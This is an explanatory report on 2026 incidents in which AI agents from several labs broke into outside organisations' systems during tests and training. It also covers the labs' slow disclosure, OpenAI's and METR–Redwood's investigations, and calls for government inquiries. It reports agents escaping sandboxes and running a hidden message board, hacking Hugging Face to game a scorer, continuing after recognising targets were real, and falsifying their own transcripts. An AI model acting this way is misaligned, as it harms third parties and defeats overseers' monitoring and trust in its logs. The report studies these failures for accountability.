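# Public inquiries into AI lab incidents, and what labs owe regulators and the public

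## What happened in 2026, and how did it come to light?

A public inquiry into an AI incident is an investigation led by a government, regulator or parliament that either hears evidence in public or publishes its findings. An investigation that does neither is still an official inquiry. Public inquiries became practically important in 2026, when AI models that several companies were training or testing got into other organisations' computer systems. The companies themselves supplied most of what outsiders know about these events, sometimes months later and in one case only after a newspaper asked.

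In this field, a lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that develops the most capable AI models. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. While a chatbot returns an answer, an agent can search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, often with no person watching the individual steps. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. In training, which comes earlier, the developer gives the model tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Training and evaluation often take place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems.

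An outside-system incident occurs when a lab's agent enters or acts on a system whose owner had not opened it to the agent. These incidents range from serious break-ins to much smaller acts, such as leaving messages on someone else's website. Once a lab knows of an incident, it can tell the affected organisation or a regulator (notification), and it can tell the public (publication). Notification and publication can be months apart.

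Labs test their models for hacking skill, often with the kind of capture-the-flag exercise described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tester gives the model a fictional scenario, tells it that a secret (the "flag") is on another machine in the network, and lets it choose how to get there. Publicly released models run behind classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity, but labs switch these off for hacking tests. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident explains that the company does this to estimate the most that a model can do. If a classifier blocked the task, testers would learn that the classifier works but not what a person could do with the model after getting round it, which they need to know to decide how much protection the model requires.

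With the classifiers switched off, the models in Anthropic's tests still had their ordinary safety training. But this arrangement relies heavily on the sandbox, and Anthropic wrote that such tests are safe only if the containment is adequate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill, to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. By OpenAI's account, agents in these tests reached the open internet from July 8 and searched for material that would help them pass, including the test's solutions. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was a likely place to find it. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents got into part of the production systems that run the company's live service and took credentials, some internal data and four private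 code repositories. They also used systems belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed Modal's part in the incident at the end of the month.

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. Its staff shut the attacker out and reported the matter to law enforcement. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. Staff had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but could not work out whose model was behind it. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described it as an attack by agents of unknown origin.

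OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, but nobody yet connected it to the breach. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference and identified this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) published a statement that its models had carried out the breach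 with the production classifiers off.

OpenAI therefore tied its agents to the breach on July 20, but some of its staff had seen agents misbehaving before then. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using the internet against the rules around May 26, and responders looked into related activity on June 27 and July 5. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had not noticed for weeks, which is a little too simple, because they had noticed parts of what was happening. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26 after a company investigation, meaning one that a lab runs into its own incident. It had also agreed terms with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for a commissioned investigation of how the models behaved.

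### Anthropic, Meta and the British tests

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and by July 24 it had found break-ins at three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic sent notices on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

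In the case Anthropic ranked as the most serious of the three, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as an exercise's fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic had told all three models in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic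 called a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September 10.

Irregular's name came up again within a week, when Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test with Irregular. Meta had not volunteered this. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published by the news site The Information, broke the story, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said the Muse Spark 1.1 model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Fortune (2026) credited The Information and obtained Meta's confirmation, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error, as at Anthropic.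 Meta did not name the company, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its statement "very brief and vague". The parts of the statement that reporters quoted give no date for the test, Meta's discovery or any notice to the victim.

At about the same time, OpenAI posted an account of two more incidents, both in tests that other bodies had run on its models. One was again at Irregular, where a fictional target had the same name as a real website, as before. The other was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models. AISI published a technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison summarised in a running list of such cases. According to Willison (2026), AISI ran its tests from July 25 to July 28, and most of the trouble came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, with some from GPT-5.6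 Sol. Unlike the labs, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. In 122 attempts, it counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, including an effort to trick real people into accepting malicious code. The efforts failed and AISI knows of no harm, so this is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

### September: researchers, reporters and government sites

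The summer's disclosures concerned hacking tests, but in September it emerged that agents doing more routine work had also been active on other people's websites. On September 4, four researchers published evidence of roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI's agents had been using it as a message board while they worked on web research tasks. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed silent for weeks.

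According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI explained that it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. It said the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The owner of a wiki with thousands of unwanted posts may not care much which label applies. On September 9, Nolan (2026) reported further sites in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Soon afterwards, three of the four wiki researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

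Google's case became public on September 18. Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May. Google had known since July and said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. According to Willison's account of the *Journal*'s report, Google had not thought the matter worth publishing because the model did the companies no harm and ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Both claims are Google's own assessment. They may well be right, but Google has not named the companies, and a victim's silence is poor evidence that no harm was done, since the victims in the Anthropic cases had noticed nothing.

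A week later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. They had collected public information from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that the company said it found no use of SEC credentials and no access to nonpublic information there. But the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), reports that the agents went beyond their instructions by reposting SEC material elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI paused training its latest models within hours of the disclosure.

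On the same day, Transluce, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of any impact. OpenAI did not confirm the attempt. Transluce had also found odd activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of five states, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. The phrase "the US government sites" therefore covers several events, some that OpenAI has admitted and others that outsiders have traced to it with varying confidence.

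### Disclosures from October onwards

By October 7 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, had checked its own sites and found OpenAI's agents there too. They had edited pages, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a database. On October 9 Anthropic described activity by its agents on websites that it did not name. Two sources told the *New York Times* (quoted by Willison) that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the State Department's website, and that nobody had processed them. In early November *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, by the lawyer Carlson (2026), listed known cases involving a research organisation's nonpublic data and an altered third-party database.

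One later case falls outside the pattern because a research company, Trajectory Labs, ran the test rather than an AI lab. On October 20, about 40 of its agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, looking for administrator credentials and confidential results. Trajectory had given them a task with no solution and told them never to stop. Epoch noticed the probing. AndreyEx's Russian-language *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) recounts that the case became widely known on November 16 from what both organisations had published. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

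### How long disclosure took

The table gives the dates of the main incidents, including the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported that breach to the authorities on September 10, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. Delays are counted from the first day of each incident. Where the record gives only a month, the delay is a range.

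| Incident (all 2026) | Event | Lab or tester found it | Affected party notified | First publication | Who published first | Days from event to first publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16; OpenAI July 21 | Victim | 5; OpenAI 10 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Earliest in April | July 24 | July 27; one not reached by July 30 | July 30 | Lab | 91–120 for the earliest |
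| Unnamed company (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 | Press | Unknown |
| AISI tests (Anthropic and OpenAI models) | July 25–28 | Unknown | Unknown | By August 5 | Government | At most 11 |
| DSEwiki (OpenAI) | From May 11 | Weeks before publication | Unknown | September 4 | Outside researchers | 116 |
| Three companies (Google) | May | July | Unknown | September 18 | Press | 110–140 |
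| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | Unknown | September 10 | Between September 10 and 25 | Government | 72–116 |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | September 25 | Lab; outside researchers the same day | Roughly 1–4 months |
| Wikimedia sites (OpenAI) | From May 12 | Unknown | Unknown | By October 7 | Victim | At most 148 |

A lab was the first to publish in two of the nine rows of the table. In one more, AISI was the first, reporting on its own test. In the other six, the public first heard from a victim, a reporter, a head of government or people who were actively looking.

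The delays also have different causes. Anthropic was slow to notice its breaches but then acted fairly quickly. At least 85 days passed between the earliest breach and the discovery, after which it took three days to give notice and another three to publish. Google took at least a month to find its breaches and then kept them from the public for another 49 to 79 days. OpenAI published one day after linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and was investigating it with outside specialists, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet for long. The German wiki case is a better guide to how OpenAI acted when nobody else knew, and in that case it waited until researchers had published.

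Only three rows in the table give a notification date, and in the Medicare case that date is 72 to 101 days after the event. An organisation that does not know of a break-in cannot change its passwords or warn its users, so the wait for notification matters at least as much as the wait for a public statement.

The table's nine rows give little indication of how often such incidents happen. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of other website owners, according to the Bulgarian news report *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, and most of those cases have no public account with dates. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it was reviewing agent activity in order of severity, so the milder cases would tend to surface last. Only two sources give anything like a rate, and neither figure can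 be applied to other labs. Anthropic found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI counted 19 instances in 122 attempts. AISI had left the internet open and included failed efforts in its count, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins in tests it believed were closed off from the internet.

The table also understates the delays, because it includes only incidents that somebody has found and disclosed. Slow cases from the autumn, unlike those from the spring, have not had time to appear. If an agent broke into a company's systems in September and its lab took as long to disclose it as Google did with the May breaches, the public would hear of it between late December and mid-February.

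## What did the companies' own and commissioned investigations find?

METR and Redwood Research published a joint report on their commissioned investigation of the Hugging Face incident on August 26, 2026, the same day OpenAI released its technical report. METR is a nonprofit that tests the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. Three people wrote the joint report.

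### What OpenAI found in its own systems

Many agents in OpenAI's research sandboxes had no direct route to the internet but still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a program that keeps copies of software packages on a company's own network. In its report, OpenAI traces the trouble to this arrangement. On May 12 an agent in training, unable to get a file it needed, left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26 agents had found a flaw that let them use Artifactory to fetch web pages, and on June 26 they gained administrator rights over it.

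The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents remained active in Artifactory for another week, until their traffic brought it down on July 4. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt server.

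OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But OpenAI's responders had identified the board on June 27. The company does not explain whether the finding never reached those leaders or reached them without much emphasis. It also does not explain what happened to the observation that an internal team made in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says a separate review of how it handles such incidents is continuing.

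The report gives much more detail about the models. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. The research prototype behind most of the attack had been trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

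OpenAI then searched the prototype's training records and found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused harm. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a positive score. This sort of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the prototype. I think this is the most useful finding in the report, and only OpenAI could have made it, since nobody else had the records.

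The company also disclosed damage that its early statements had not covered. Agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. On July 19, six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, agents in OpenAI's own network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Some of OpenAI's more reassuring claims rest on its own retrospective tests. It says the monitoring it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its commercial products cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both claims may be true, but a company that has studied an incident for a month knows what its monitor should look for. In October, a METR employee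 and a Redwood employee finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. The testers were deliberately trying to beat the system, so their results don't refute the claim about July, but they are a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

OpenAI says that for its own report it worked with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding. According to the full report, OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. The report does not specify which findings CrowdStrike checked.

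### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked for METR as a contractor. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their terms unusually fully. According to the report, they agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.

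OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. This excluded the message boards of May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The agreement left out several other subjects too:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security damage went
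- how OpenAI had run its own investigation, and whether its planned fixes were any good

A day before signing, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation should cover. The Decoder reports that METR wanted a root-cause analysis to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry, which left the root-cause analysis to OpenAI itself.

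OpenAI staff also chose the material. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and from transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

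| Time at OpenAI | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then some 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too unsure of the data to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Sampling suggested that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Over 90% of the agents' activity on the board covered |

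OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators drew a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agent activity. It then supplied a much broader collection, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

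On August 3, the investigators asked for broader data, but said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI at first chose to go without the data because collecting it would take too long. The broader data, once collected, changed the results. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

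It is unclear whether the three investigators signed a nondisclosure agreement. Their description of the terms does not mention one, although OpenAI's right to remove any nonpublic information would have much the same effect. METR had earlier worked under a nondisclosure agreement when it reviewed the methods of OpenAI's safety experiments on a model called gpt-oss-120b, and it had to submit its text for OpenAI's review and approval (METR, 2025). METR also tells its staff not to use nonpublic information when commenting on labs (METR, 2026). So even without a signed agreement, the investigators would probably not discuss whatever OpenAI removed.

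OpenAI commented on successive drafts between August 2 and August 24, and made redactions in the later rounds. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed details of how it trained and used the research prototype, citing intellectual property. The published report of Wijk and colleagues opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a safeguard, because OpenAI could not secretly delete a finding without making the statement false. But it protects only the conclusions the investigators were allowed to reach, and a detail about training could matter a great deal to someone asking a question outside the seven. Senator Josh Hawley has since complained about redactions.

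The investigators took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000, for their analysis. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it had little need for OpenAI's money, though it does need OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators write that they kept in mind the risk of discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

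### How the agents behaved, and why

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, although all of them should have been working in isolation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

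According to the investigators, the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer that they expected to check their work. Each ExploitGym task asked an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a flag. For many tasks this was impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser aim.

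As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never made that check. The agents attacked another company's systems to get around it, when they could have submitted the flags they had worked out.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Another recognised malicious activity and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

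The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, since the investigators checked the final data for completeness and could match almost every sampled message to an agent. Claims about how agents reasoned deserve more caution because AI analysts did most of the reading. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so the investigators relied on analysts built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the analyst had lied to them, but they are not sure they would have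 caught it. They also could not question the prototype, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers as well.

### Where the two reports disagree

The reports agree on the broad story. Both found that the research prototype did most of the damage, that impossible tasks led the agents to look for shortcuts, and that the agents put far more effort into fooling automated scorers than into fooling people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent inquiries, because both relied on OpenAI's records and OpenAI says the outside work informed its own analysis. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their remit.

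OpenAI's account and the joint report differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Some evidence supports this, since agents asked on the board for material about the tests and downloaded a large private file of test data. But the joint report gives a closer account of the agents' reasoning, and it fits better with the discovery that they could already generate the flags. The motive affects which precautions would work. A lab could reduce the risk by keeping answers off the internet if agents wanted them, but this would not have helped much if the agents already had the answers and wanted to know how the scorer would judge them.

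The accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found false tool output in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed the word REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST, because the agent had secretly substituted another command. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI's statement can be true only if its monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators. Neither report establishes whether they do, which matters for any later inquiry that proposes to treat such logs as evidence.

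The joint report cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the targets could not be broken through the intended weakness, but OpenAI found that 22% of tasks had defeated every model. The lower figure could mean that models broke some of those targets by unintended routes, or that the developers' estimate is too high.

Both reports also leave out why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, who approved the return to testing on July 7, and what those people knew at the time. The joint investigation could not examine whether the agents had attacked targets unconnected with Hugging Face. OpenAI describes two other intrusions that helped the attack, but identifies one of the services involved only as "Organization 1".

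### The wider searches by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's July review of its cybersecurity evaluations was much simpler and took a week from start to publication. It identified six offending runs, few enough for people to read closely, and did not require reconstructing the joint behaviour of hundreds of agents.

The review was limited by its scope, though, and Anthropic's disclosures in the autumn showed that the July findings did not cover everything its agents had done. The findings are also difficult for outsiders to check. Anyone can compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the attack, but the victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had no observations of their own to offer. The account of the misunderstanding with Irregular also comes from only one of the two parties involved.

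OpenAI's log review is far larger, covering about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and extending well beyond the Hugging Face incident. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of website owners. That number is best read as a minimum, because the company had started with the most severe activity and was still working through the rest.

A person cannot read 50 petabytes, so a review of this kind has to rely on automated searches, which can miss important evidence. In the joint investigation, an early AI search for deception missed the falsified transcripts altogether, and a later search designed to find them still overlooked cases that the investigators knew about. That collection had only about 1,300 transcripts, and three specialists were overseeing the work. If OpenAI's search finds nothing about a particular website, that is therefore weak evidence that its agents left the site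 alone. OpenAI's ranking by severity also determines who is told first, and a site's owner might rank the same event differently, as the German wiki case suggests.

### Is this a good way to investigate an incident?

The outside investigation had considerable strengths. The investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, and published four weeks later. They knew enough about AI agents to reconstruct missing time stamps and to notice that their data was incomplete. OpenAI gave them unredacted chains of thought, which labs seldom show outsiders. It also switched off the safety classifiers that were obstructing their analysis and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. When their sampling revealed that evidence was missing, OpenAI supplied it. A less cooperative lab could have limited them to two days and a few hundred selected transcripts.

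The main objection to the arrangement is that the investigators had no power to demand anything, so the quality of their report depended on OpenAI's decision to invite them back. If OpenAI had declined, they would have published an honest report with a warning about incomplete data, and the falsified transcripts would probably have gone unmentioned. Another lab, or OpenAI in a more embarrassing case, might well decline. Readers would then have trouble telling whether there was little to find or the lab had shown the investigators little.

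OpenAI's control over scope seems to me a bigger problem than its control over wording. The redactions are at least partly visible, and the investigators could object to them, but readers can't see from the report which questions the agreement excluded. OpenAI let outsiders examine its models' conduct in great detail but kept the examination of its own conduct in-house. The public therefore has good evidence about what some 1,200 agents did in one week of July, but only OpenAI's account of why people there let the tests continue after seeing agents misuse the same server in June.

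## Who has called for a government inquiry, and does their argument hold?

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, outsiders began asking the American government to investigate. OpenAI did not publish its technical report for almost another month, so the early requests relied on company statements and press coverage.

### The letters and calls

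Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies sent the July 30 letter to President Trump. Brad Carson, the group's president and a former congressman, led the letter with Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of The Alliance for Secure AI. Thirteen others signed, most from AI policy or safety organisations. One of them, Branch (2026) of the consumer group Public Citizen, separately argued for congressional hearings the same day in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, which called the breach a "foreseeable governance failure". Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) followed on July 31 with support from dozens of organisations, including environmental and voting-rights groups.

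On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters with various colleagues. His office published the letter to OpenAI, which 29 members signed (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) summarises the letter to Anthropic, which has 22 signatures. The third letter went to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

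Two more calls came in September. Arnold and Llerena proposed a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents in a Guardian essay, which Common Dreams covered in *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). Later that month, Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) advised Congress on behalf of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

| Date (2026) | Who asked | Body addressed | Form of inquiry | What it should answer |
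|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Carson, Steinhauser and 13 others | President Trump | Investigation by the administration, with independent auditors | How the breach occurred; whether safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate; how to prevent another |
| July 30 | Branch | Congress | Immediate oversight hearings, with all incident reports and technical findings | What happened after Hugging Face repelled the attack and before OpenAI discovered it; which new laws the public needs |
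| July 31 | Public Citizen and dozens of others | Congress | Congressional investigation | Whether developing and testing the most capable models requires stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight |
| August 10 | House Democrats | OpenAI and Anthropic | Written answers and public release of logs, plus congressional hearings | Timeline, earlier warnings, monitoring, the models' objectives, steps to prevent a repeat |
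| August 10 | House Democrats | Speaker Johnson | Open hearings, with chief executives under oath and independent experts | Causes; any negligence; what regulation would prevent a repeat |
| By September 8 | Arnold and Llerena | Congress, which would have to create the agency | New federal agency modelled on air accident investigators | A standing remit for AI incidents |
| September 29 | Toh | Congress | Congressional investigation | Which systemic failures lay behind the incidents, with a view to regulation |

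The House Democrats wanted evidence in public and under oath. Carson and Steinhauser did not ask for open hearings or for the government to publish its findings, so a private report to the White House would have satisfied their request. They did not specify which agency should do the work, though they sent copies to the acting attorney general, the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, and two senior White House advisers.

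The Democrats' 23 questions to OpenAI, many with several parts, were also the most specific. The Democrats asked whether anyone had warned the company of the risk, whether staff had followed its rules for telling senior managers about incidents, how often in the past year a model had acted outside its permitted boundary, and what OpenAI still did not know. These questions concern the company's conduct as much as the model's. The commissioned investigation by METR and Redwood Research left most of the questions about the company's conduct to OpenAI.

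The Democrats asked good questions but could not compel answers, because members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas by themselves. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out that only Johnson could bring about the hearings they wanted. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* expressed doubt that a Republican Congress would act on a request from liberal-leaning groups, although a Republican senator opened an inquiry in September.

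By mid-September, some of the pressure had shifted from investigation to legislation, and two groups asked Congress for new rules but not for an inquiry. On September 15, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for new laws on AI oversight, security and transparency. The next day, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

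This shift raises an awkward question about the earlier calls: what would an inquiry add if the callers already knew the cause and the cure? Branch had already listed his remedies in July, among them compulsory testing before release and standard rules for reporting incidents. An inquiry might delay such remedies, but it could also establish whether the June warnings at OpenAI failed to reach senior managers or reached them and had no effect. Someone drafting a reporting rule would benefit from knowing this, because a rule about telling managers would help in the first case and do very little in the second.

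### The argument and the air-crash comparison

None of the callers sets out the case step by step, but they share most of this argument:

1. People outside the lab bore a risk that they had not accepted.
2. The lab controls most of the evidence about what went wrong.
3. The lab has reasons to tell the story in its own favour.
4. Other labs, possible victims and lawmakers need the lessons.
5. An independent body with legal powers should therefore investigate.

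In the Washington Post's report on his letter, Carson compared the breach to an air crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates airliner crashes in the United States, and nobody expects the airline's own report to settle the matter. Arnold and Llerena took the NTSB as their model.

The comparison works well for the first premise, because Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's safeguards, just as a householder has no say in the maintenance of planes overhead. It also works for the fourth, because a faulty part in one aircraft is probably in others of the same type, and the mistakes of 2026 occurred at several labs.

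The comparison with a plane crash is weaker on severity, because major crashes kill people and nobody died in July. Arnold and Llerena concede that the breach was less serious. A closer match might be a manufacturer's test flight that came down in a neighbour's field and damaged the fence. But air investigators also examine some near misses, so this difference weakens the comparison but doesn't invalidate it.

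A bigger difference is that people notice plane crashes. The victims Anthropic first contacted had noticed nothing, and an AI version of the NTSB could not have investigated their cases until somebody told it about them. Without a duty to report incidents, it would mostly investigate those that victims' security teams were good enough to detect.

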